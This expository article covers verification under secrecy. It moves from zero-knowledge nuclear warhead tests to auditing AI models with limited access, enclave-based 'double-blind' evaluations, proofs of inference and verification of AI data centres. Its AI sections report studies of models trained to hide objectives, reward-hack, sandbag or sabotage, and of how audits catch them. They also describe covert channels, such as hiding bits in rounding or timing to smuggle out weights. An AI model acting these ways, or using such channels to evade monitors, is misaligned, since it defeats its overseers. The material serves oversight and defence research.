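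Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, work out a harder case with ten objects, nine of them fakes. The inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of putting the one honest set behind the trusted example. If a mismatch also has a 10 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the host escapes detection with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

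A second independent round reduces that to less than 4 per cent.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston had shown only in computer simulations that such tests could tell warheads from fakes. In their 2012 paper, which simulated an earlier design with random preloads, the test detected when 800 grams of plutonium were missing and when lead replaced the plutonium.

### The experiment with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues then built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In place of a warhead, they used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood. They put seven bubble detectors behind it and fired neutrons of a single energy at it from one direction. They made ten short exposures of each object and added up the bubble counts, which gave an effective N_max of 1,191.

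The experiment tested four fakes and one object identical to the original. For each detector, the difference from N_max was squared and divided by the expected noise. The sum over all seven detectors should be about 7 for a genuine object.

| Object under the hood | Sum over seven detectors | Chance of a sum at least this high from an honest object |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pattern | 6.6 | 47% |
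| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube swapped for aluminium | 18 | 1.3% |

The first three fakes were obvious, but the fourth, the aluminium swap, was borderline. It would have passed if the two sides had set the false alarm probability at 1 per cent. A limit of 5 per cent would have caught it but would also have rejected one genuine object in 20.

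Part of the trouble was noise from slight differences between the detectors and errors in measuring the original object. Together these raised the standard deviation from the ideal 35 bubbles to about 54. More exposures would reduce both errors. The host also has a reason to measure the original precisely, because a fixed error in the preloads could leak information over many inspections.

The results are real measurements, and the identical object gave a flat pattern, as the theory predicts. But the experiment used no plutonium or uranium, and the test objects had far simpler shapes than a warhead.

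### What a failed test gives away

The test hides the design only when everything matches. If the neutron source failed to switch on, tube A would contain only its 500 preloaded bubbles, and an inspector could subtract 500 from 1,200 to get the secret 700. If the warhead were slightly out of position, the counts would reveal outlines of its parts.

Small errors can also accumulate over repeated tests. Suppose a misalignment adds 5 bubbles to one tube. A single test would not reveal this, because the count has a standard deviation of 35. Over 400 tests with the same misalignment, the excess would total 2,000 bubbles against a standard deviation of about 690, which is enough to notice.

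*Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) records a 2014 discussion in which a panel of American weapons-laboratory scientists raised these problems. One of their remedies is to mix up the detectors before anyone reads their counts, so that a bad reading shows that something is wrong but not where. The panel wasn't sure this was safe, because the spread of the counts might still reveal something. Another remedy is to let the host check the dose before the inspector sees any results, but the host could then withhold results that would expose its cheating.

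Philippe and colleagues see an advantage in the leak because a host that cheats risks exposing its own secrets, which may discourage it from trying. But an honest host with badly aligned equipment runs the same risk.

### Slower neutrons and simpler electronics

Fast neutrons show shape well, but slower ones are better at telling isotopes apart. Each isotope absorbs neutrons especially strongly at certain energies, called *resonances*. Uranium-235 has one at 8.8 electronvolts and uranium-238 has one at 6.7. Slower neutrons take longer to reach a detector, so the arrival times show which energies are missing.

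To hide the warhead's composition, the host places a foil whose own composition is secret in the beam. The inspector sees only the combined absorption of the foil and the warhead. The same foil stays in place for the trusted example and the object under test, so two matching warheads should still give matching results. Hecla and Danagoulian simulated this method in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), but left open how much the small differences between genuine warheads would matter. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), by Engel and Danagoulian, describes a later laboratory demonstration.

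Those methods record a full spectrum of arrival times, and it is hard to prove that so much data contains no secret. Kowitt and colleagues therefore replaced the digital electronics with about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, that are large enough to check one by one. The circuit counts neutrons in only two agreed time windows and displays the count on a row of lights. The first window, 54 to 58 microseconds after the neutron pulse, covers the uranium-235 resonance. The second, 95 to 105 microseconds after the pulse, covers a period when neither uranium isotope has a resonance. The detailed signal from the detector passes through only 15 of the components.

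Dividing the first count rate by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. In measurements at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine warhead, gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008. Depleted uranium, standing in for a fake, gave 0.482 ± 0.016. The gap is about six standard deviations, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

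The two samples were easy to tell apart, since one was about 92 per cent uranium-235 and the other had very little. The result also leaves out data from a day when the neutron source's output was unstable. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested plutonium, or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. Their code repository is called "Electric cryptography for analog arms control", but the foil does the encrypting and the circuit only discards data.

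A simpler circuit is easier to check, but somebody could still swap a part. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply several copies of the instrument and the host take all but two of them apart. With ten copies, they put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at 1 in 45, which is the chance that two rigged copies both escape being taken apart. A single rigged copy would escape one time in five, so the host also needs to be confident that one is not enough to steal the secret.

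The inspector, on the other hand, worries that the host will swap the detectors. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes bubble detectors whose internal pattern scatters laser light in a way that is very hard to copy. Before taking each detector to the host's site, the inspector makes a private record of how it responds to the laser.

### If the trusted example is a fake

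A template test can show only that an object matches the example. Marleau and colleagues point out that all the objects a host declares could match one another and still be empty containers. They saw no alternative to having an independently trusted warhead present at every inspection. The zero-knowledge method therefore has the same initialisation problem as the exercise in Norway.

The usual solution is to take the example warhead from a missile on duty. In Engel and Danagoulian's version, inspectors arrive at a missile base unannounced and pick a weapon at random, and both sides guard it until they have removed the pit. To have a good chance of passing off a fake, a country would have to put fakes on many of the missiles it relies on for its defence.

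Marleau and colleagues suggest strengthening this by picking several warheads and checking that they match one another. Suppose a country has secretly put identical fakes on half of its missiles, and inspectors pick five at random. The chance that all five are fakes is about 3 per cent. About 94 per cent of the time, the five include both real and fake warheads, and a reliable comparison would reveal the mixture.

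This is a good solution for weapons in service, but it doesn't help with retired types that no missile carries any more, which are among the warheads a future treaty would most need to cover. The inspectors would also have to guard the example for as long as they used it, possibly for years, and participants in the Norwegian exercise found it hard to keep seals on a wall for a week.

The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* is more resigned to any agreement leaving some doubt. Inspectors may be able to spot a fake with fairly high certainty, but they can't prove that a warhead is real without opening it.

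### Waiting until the material is no longer secret

In his 2020 chapter *Verification of Nuclear Disarmament without Access to Sensitive Information*, the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig proposes avoiding the sensitive measurement altogether. Under his approach, known as *deferred verification*, a state declares how much weapons material it has and dismantles its warheads in private. Inspectors measure the plutonium and uranium only when the material enters the disposal process, by which time its shape and composition are no longer secret. The Trilateral Initiative had planned something similar for its conversion plants, where inspectors would have used ordinary methods to measure the material coming out.

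Suppose a state declares 10,000 kilograms of plutonium and eventually hands over 9,500. Inspectors can see that 500 kilograms are missing, more than 60 times the IAEA's eight-kilogram threshold, without knowing any warhead's design or using an information barrier or a trusted example.

The drawback is delay, because the state could hold back its last warheads for years, and inspectors would not know that anything was missing until the deliveries stopped. They also could not find material the state had never declared, though the warhead tests have that weakness too. The approach suits a state that is giving up all its nuclear weapons, because if a state keeps some, inspectors can't tell whether undelivered plutonium is in those weapons or somewhere else.

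Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a list of Podvig's work, summarises a 2022 volume he edited on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It describes disarmament under that treaty as a cooperative process that goes with a deep transformation of the state, and verification mainly as a way for the state to show its commitment. That is reasonable for a country that has decided to disarm, but two rivals cutting their arsenals while suspecting each other would probably want evidence sooner.

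### Fakes that a hostile host might build

Experimenters know which of their objects are fake because they made them. A hostile host could spend years designing a fake for one particular test, and it would also control the building, the power supply and most of the staff. Philippe and colleagues explicitly assume that any significantly different object will look different from at least one angle and at one neutron energy. Their results with four fakes, each a different pattern of cubes, are consistent with this assumption but cannot establish it for every object a weapons laboratory could build.

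Exercises with friendly hosts have a similar limit. Norway and the United Kingdom identified several moments when the host could have diverted material or faked a result, but the hosts had no real reason to try. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written by vulnerability assessors, reports that they often find measures in nuclear safeguards that look secure but would do little to stop a determined adversary.

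Marleau and colleagues suggest that the inspector bring an object that ought to fail, to prove that the equipment is measuring something. But suppose, in the earlier example, the inspector knows that this object lets through enough neutrons to make 600 bubbles in tube A. The tube would read about 1,100, so the inspector could subtract 600 to find the preload of 500, and then subtract that from 1,200 to find the secret 700. Philippe and colleagues could show that their detectors worked because they could look at the results for all four fakes, which a real host could not let an inspector do.

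## Experiments and pilots in auditing AI models with limited access

Philippe and colleagues tested their warhead detectors by putting the wrong metal cubes under a hood. AI researchers similarly train a fault into a model on purpose and see whether auditors can find it. They can also vary what the auditors may look at to measure how much each extra piece of access helps.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of billions of numbers called *weights*, arranged in layers. As the model processes text, each layer produces other numbers called *activations* and passes them to the next. An auditor with *black-box access* can only send queries and read the replies, while one with *white-box access* can also examine the weights and activations.

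Developers guard a model's weights because anyone who copies them has the model. Black-box access exposes less, but it still leaks information. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which outsiders used only queries to extract training data or to train an imitation of the model.

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits require more than black-box access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that auditors need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. Experiments support this argument for some faults but not for others.

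### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of *reward hacking*, getting high scores in training without doing what the designers wanted. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

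The result suggests that more access helps, but it rests on a single black-box team. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which of the two mattered.

AI agents can repeat an auditing game because they start afresh each time, whereas human auditors can't replay it once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found the secret objective in 13 per cent of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Success depended on a tool for searching the training data and on interpretability tools, which translate activations into concepts a reader can understand. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

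In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison and got a different result. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into language models, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run.

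With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58 per cent. It used a second AI to write many fragments of text, which the model under audit continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents tended to reveal it in these continuations.

White-box tools did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. One tool, which altered the activations to make the model more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often produced false confessions, which led the investigator to waste time on false leads. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

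Part of the problem was the investigator, a fairly small model that often failed to use good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that how they packaged a tool for the investigator mattered as much as the tool itself, though they say this may change as investigators become more capable. Their result also suggests that developers could make a small concession by offering auditors plain-text continuation, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. This wouldn't require sharing any weights.

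Black-box audits work best when the model's written output reveals the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. An auditing agent found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. Its black-box success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias.

More access may not be enough when somebody has trained the model to hide the fault. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform on tests and gave others harmless oddities to confuse the auditors. With white-box access, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a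 coin for each model.

Auditors have done better against models that do not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent inside Anthropic identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared both harmless ones.

### Trading access for more questions

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor who is refused access can make up for it with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called *probes*, to carry out three kinds of audit. For each audit, they varied the number of the model's layers the probe could see, the number of queries it had and the probe's size.

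One audit estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the model's internals reduced the estimate's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

Another audit tried to detect a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different one. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. An overseer has the same problem when the inspected party can falsify every answer. Access to the model's activations helped because those supplied with the false response didn't match the query. A more determined developer might fake the activations too, although faking them consistently across many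 layers is harder than changing one answer.

The remaining audit tested whether a probe could detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights each. The probe's accuracy is measured as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
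|---|---|---|
| Replies, with or without word probabilities | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus activations from one layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer's activations helped the auditor more than having 30 times as many transcripts, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. If that result holds more widely, a developer could satisfy this kind of auditor by sharing the activations of a single layer, without disclosing the weights.

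The result didn't carry over well to new kinds of lie. The probes had learned from models instructed to lie. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but averaged 0.67 on others, and scored close to chance on one. More access sometimes made them worse, probably because they learned details specific to the lies in their training data. The value of access also depended on the model. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on one model and 0.78 on another, so a rule based on the first could give auditors of the second too little access.

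The first two audits used small artificial classifiers, and all three used labelled examples. A real auditor would need to obtain labelled lies, and the developer may be the only party that has them.

### Sealed processors and signed reports

An auditor may have secrets too, such as test questions that the developer could use for training. Normally either the auditor sends the questions to the developer's computers or the developer sends the weights to the auditor's. With *confidential computing*, both sides instead send their secrets to a sealed part of a processor, called an *enclave*. Anthropic explains that even the computer's operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, and that the hardware disables the debugging features that could reveal or alter what the program is doing.

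Before sending anything, each side needs to know which program is running inside. The enclave provides this information through *attestation*, a signed report from the hardware. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process in detail:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to make a signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
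2. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each layer of software before running it.
3. The chip signs a report containing these fingerprints and a new public key for the enclave. The report also includes a random number chosen by the party asking for it, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, either side can work out the correct fingerprint itself.
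5. Each side encrypts its secrets so that only this enclave can read them. The chip keeps the enclave's memory encrypted with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.
6. The program runs and releases only the result that both sides approved.

Attestation addresses the same problem as the information barriers for warheads, where the inspector had to be sure nobody had tampered with the box. Comparing fingerprints is much easier than taking apart electronics. But a fingerprint only identifies a program, and somebody still has to read the program to check that it won't copy the secrets out.

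That is awkward when the program is a trade secret, as the code that runs a commercial AI model often is. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions. These are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

### Google's double-blind pilot

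In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first test of a proprietary model in which neither side could see the other's secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran in an enclave on Google's cloud, using an Nvidia H100 processor and software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

Two organisations tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry body that maintains AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class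 AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses. In the MLCommons test, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses.

In 2024, Anthropic and the British AI safety institute tried a similar arrangement with no secrets at stake, using a five-question test and GPT-2, which was already public. The 2026 pilot was an advance because both sides had secrets they wanted to protect. Medical researchers are adopting the same approach. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical AI on patient records without exposing the records or the model's code.

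Trask and colleagues put the extra computing overhead at less than 5 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. They say the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. Sealed hardware protects its users if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude, and here the cloud company also owned the model under test. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but couldn't reproduce the exact builds, because each build required private signing keys. Google also found it too difficult to rebuild the model's software entirely from open-source parts, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect.

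The arrangement therefore gives good protection against a careless leak, such as test questions ending up in a log that Google later uses for training, but weaker protection against a company determined to read the questions. A hostile host may not need to break the encryption, because it can infer a prompt's words by tracking which parts of memory a language model uses as it splits up the prompt. This attack works on the kind of Intel enclave used in the pilot.

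Using a different cloud company would remove one conflict of interest but not the dependence on the chip maker. Anyone who obtained a chip's secret keys could sign false reports, and outsiders can't inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software. Trask and colleagues point out that this software is identical for every customer, so a cloud operator can't use it to target a particular one. That would reassure a company more than it would a government that suspects the manufacturer of working for a rival state.

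### Looking inside a model without taking it away

Google's evaluators could send questions and read answers, but they couldn't examine the model's activations. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed an enclave in which auditors could record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, and trace which parts of the model handle each piece of text. The weights would stay inside the enclave, and further controls would restrict what the auditors could take out.

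McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report a test of this approach in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave. The test used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight Nvidia processors. Sealing the hardware slowed the model by 33 to 38 per cent during inspection, compared with about 7 per cent in ordinary use.

Most of the difference arises because the inspection software turns off a shortcut. Normally the main processor records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce each word and replays them with a single command. The inspection software has to interrupt between layers to copy the activations, so the main processor sends each instruction separately, and the enclave has to encrypt the extra traffic.

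The 33 to 38 per cent figure doesn't include the slowdown from turning the shortcut off. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary unsealed operation, 1.567 seconds with inspection, and 2.168 seconds with inspection inside an enclave, nearly five times the ordinary time. That is fast enough for an audit of a few thousand questions but not for checking every reply to every customer. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could keep the shortcut for layers the auditor isn't examining.

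The controls on what leaves the enclave matter as much as the enclave's isolation. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a model has 100 layers, each producing 6,000 two-byte activations for every word. An auditor who exported all of them would take away 1.2 megabytes per word, which might be enough to train a good imitation of the model, while one who exported only a pass-or-fail verdict would take away one bit in total.

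Repeated verdicts can still reveal more together than any one does alone, so the two sides need a way to measure how much a series of them reveals. Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, though it doesn't settle his doubts about filtering against a hostile state.

### Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models

A developer that doesn't want to trust a chip maker could use a zero-knowledge proof instead. In ZkAudit, a system published in 2024, the developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced those weights. The developer can then answer an auditor's question about the data or weights and prove the answer is correct without revealing either.

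Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing Proofs*, compare the two approaches:

| | Sealed hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier has to trust | The chip's design, manufacture and operation | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Extra computing cost | Usually less than 10% | Several orders of magnitude more than the original computation |
| Who can supply secrets | Several parties, each hiding its own | One prover, who must have all of them |
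| Effect of an undetected hardware error | May produce a false proof | Produces a proof that fails |

The third row describes a serious limitation for audits with secret questions, because a developer would have to see the questions to prove how its model answered them. A zero-knowledge proof works better when the auditor's test is public and only the model is secret.

Generating proofs is also still far too slow for routine use on large models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. At 300 seconds each, proofs for a test of 10,000 questions would take one machine about five weeks.

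One proposed check requires less computation than a full proof. The developer commits to every intermediate number in the computation using a Merkle tree, the structure that let the owner of the 1,000-dial machine open one dial at a time. The verifier then picks a few random paths from the output back to the input, and the developer opens only the numbers along those paths. This can expose a developer that used a noticeably different model, because the numbers won't fit together as they should. But the check provides less certainty than a full proof, and it reveals the opened numbers to the verifier.

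*TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that such checks can take little computing time. On a model with 13 billion weights, its method added about 1 per cent to a computation of roughly ten seconds, and the verifier needed about 12 milliseconds. The method detected 96 per cent of attempts to cheat, compared with about 83 per cent for the best earlier method of its kind, and only a full cryptographic proof did better.

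A 96 per cent detection rate gives less assurance when cheating is rare. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for one query in 100, and a verifier checks 100 queries at random. If the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of detecting each substitution it checks, it has about a 62 per cent chance of catching at least one. That may be enough to deter a company that values its reputation.

### Whether users get the model that was tested

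An audit protects the public only if the audited model is the one people use. Customers usually reach a model through an *API*, a connection that lets their software send queries to the provider's computers. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could save money without the customer noticing. The provider could use a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights less precisely, skip some layers or reuse an answer to a similar question.

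Many changes to AI models have innocent reasons, but they can still make a safety test out of date. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Seven published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their queries was the one in the safety report.

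A model's name is often not enough to identify the exact system being audited. All nine providers offered dated or numbered versions of their models, but most safety reports named only a family such as "GPT-5". Anthropic came closest to identifying the exact version it had tested, although some of its results came from other internal versions. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases over 19 months. Even a fixed set of weights can behave differently if the provider changes the hidden instructions or safety filters around it.

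Abraham and Bucknall relied on one person's scoring, which a colleague checked against the evidence. They looked only at public information, so they can't say how often providers switched models. But it isn't technically difficult to let evaluators detect a switch. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and later check that the same version is running.

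A customer still has to trust the host to report the hash honestly. An enclave could remove much of the need for that trust by including the model's hash in its signed report, which customers could compare with the one in the published audit. The hash would also have to cover the hidden instructions and filters. *FlashProve-Next* aims to do the same check with a mathematical proof, which a customer's ordinary computer could use to verify that a reply came from the committed weights, instructions and settings. The proof would tolerate a small share of numerical discrepancies and rule-breaking words, so a provider could still make minor changes within those limits.

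Without such a link, outsiders can repeat the safety tests and look for changes in the results, but they may need the provider's permission. Six of the nine providers' terms of service either banned benchmarking or restricted competitive uses in ways that could cover it.

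## Designs for checking AI data centres without seeing the work

Unlike an auditor testing a known AI model, a government that has agreed with a rival to limit AI training also has to find out whether the rival is secretly training another one. It might need to check, for example, that no data centre in the rival's country carried out an undeclared training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) in the past year. US Executive Order 14110 temporarily required companies to report models trained with more than that number. About 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips would need a year at full speed to reach it.

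Inspectors could check the claim by going into every data centre and reading the code, data and logs. The code would show them how the country's companies design their models, and the data could include customers' private messages. The logs would show how much computing capacity the country has and how much of it the armed forces use.

### Four checks and six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start with declarations. The inspected party declares its large AI data centres and the work it ran on them. The verifier then has to establish four things:

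1. The declared work ran as described.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no undeclared data centres.

A cheater will look for the weakest of these checks. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching undeclared work in a known data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden one. A state that can afford to build a hidden data centre will do its undeclared work there, so the verifier has only a 30 per cent chance of catching it.

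The declarations would include model weights, training code and users' data, so Baker and colleagues want the inspected party to submit them to secure computers that release only the verdict. A list of data centres is less sensitive, though it could help an enemy choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

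Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four checks. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

The six layers come from a review of published research and 18 expert interviews. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but concede that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

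### A neutral data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how an operator could keep its data private and still prove that its computations followed the rules. It describes two approaches, both of which begin with hashed commitments to the data.

In one approach, AI chips produce commitments to the programs and data they process, using confidential computing features that some chips already have. The other leaves the chips unchanged and adds network devices that produce commitments to all the traffic. Inspectors would check the wiring and then monitor it to make sure no traffic bypassed the devices.

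In both approaches, the operator later encrypts the underlying data and sends it to a neutral data centre that the two states have built and guard together. Computers there check the data against the earlier hashes, run tests that the verifier keeps secret from the operator, and release the results without showing the verifier the data.

The chip approach requires both states to trust the chip's manufacturer. Network devices can be much simpler, so the two states could inspect them closely or even make them together in an older type of chip factory. A treaty could use both approaches, so that a cheater would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

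Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think separate monitoring devices might take only months to design and install, while new security features would take years to reach enough chips. They concede that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of the network approach, and that the neutral data centre still needs a realistic plan. The neutral centre would hold some of both states' most valuable secrets, making it an exceptionally attractive target for spies.

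### Keeping the data on the operator's site

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes holding the audit in a sealed room inside the operator's own data centre, so that the data does not have to be moved.

The warhead projects never fully settled how two rivals could trust the same electronic box. Cankaya's design avoids this problem because each side trusts only its own computers, and both inspect the simple optical parts that connect them. The most important part is a splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre that copies a light signal into two cables. An inspector can check it with a microscope.

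| Design | What the verifier receives | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, technical layers | Verdicts from secure computers, and in one layer sensor readings | The inspected party's chips, or devices that both sides have vetted |
| Baker and colleagues, layers that rely on people | Testimony and intelligence | Its informants and its own agencies |
| Harack and colleagues | Hashes, then test results from a neutral data centre | The chip maker or the network devices, and the neutral data centre |
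| Cankaya | Hashes, then a short result from a room on the operator's site | Its own computers, simple optical parts and the guards |

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot running in a data centre of this kind:

1. The question comes in over a monitored cable and the answer goes out the same way. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, picks up both along with everything else on the cable.
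2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches, without distinguishing a question from a file transfer.
3. The hashes leave through a fibre with splitters, so the operator and the verifier can both see what the tap sent. The operator's equipment also changes the timing of the signal, in case the tap has hidden a message there.
4. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and a list of what each batch contained.
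5. Weeks later, the verifier picks a random sample of hashes, which happens to include this conversation. It sends its choice into the audit room over a one-way link.
6. The operator supplies the original traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation, including the model's weights, the software versions and the number of requests the chips were processing together.
7. At least three sets of computers, one each for the operator, the verifier and a third party, check the traffic against the hashes and run the model again.
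8. If the new answer matches the old one, they check whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
9. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the room, and both sides receive it.

If everything was in order, the result can just repeat the hashes the verifier asked about. If something was wrong, it can give the hashes of the suspicious data. The verifier then knows which record to ask about but still can't read it, so this design can locate a violation as well as detect it.

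If the operator can't produce traffic that fits the hash, it fails the check. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the operator may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three sets of computers disagree, no result leaves the room and the two sides investigate. Cankaya leaves the rules for that investigation to politicians.

The audit room needs fast AI chips to repeat the work, but neither side can be sure that those chips haven't been rigged. Each party therefore uses a small, simple computer to give a fast chip the task while withholding the result that the operator reported, so that a rigged chip can't fake a match.

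### What a sample can establish

If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of all records are false, however large the data centre is.

Cankaya estimates that a fleet of 200,000 chips would handle about 17 billion requests a day, so even 0.1 per cent of them would be 17 million.

Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical. At 803 seconds per proof, 100 chips could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. This would use one chip in 2,000, and the verifier's computers would not have to handle the operator's data. The 803-second figure is for a model with 13 billion weights, and Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to take about ten times as long per proof. Reproducing a chip's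 exact rounding inside such a proof is still unsolved.

### What could still get out

Rounding also complicates checks in the audit room. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question. If the verifier tolerates small differences, the operator can hide some information in them.

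The leak could be large. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) put it at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer. Exact recomputation would stop the leak, and Cankaya has demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion weights, using software not yet optimised for speed.

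The operator's secrets could also leak, because the verifier's computers in the audit room handle the operator's weights and customer data. Even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged computer could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement, so the two sides would need to agree on how many disagreements to allow. However, the audit room might need only three racks of equipment, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

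Some of the gateway's parts already exist. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses network taps to record trading, and researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from the technical fields of network traffic. The full gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues is still a design. Their software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

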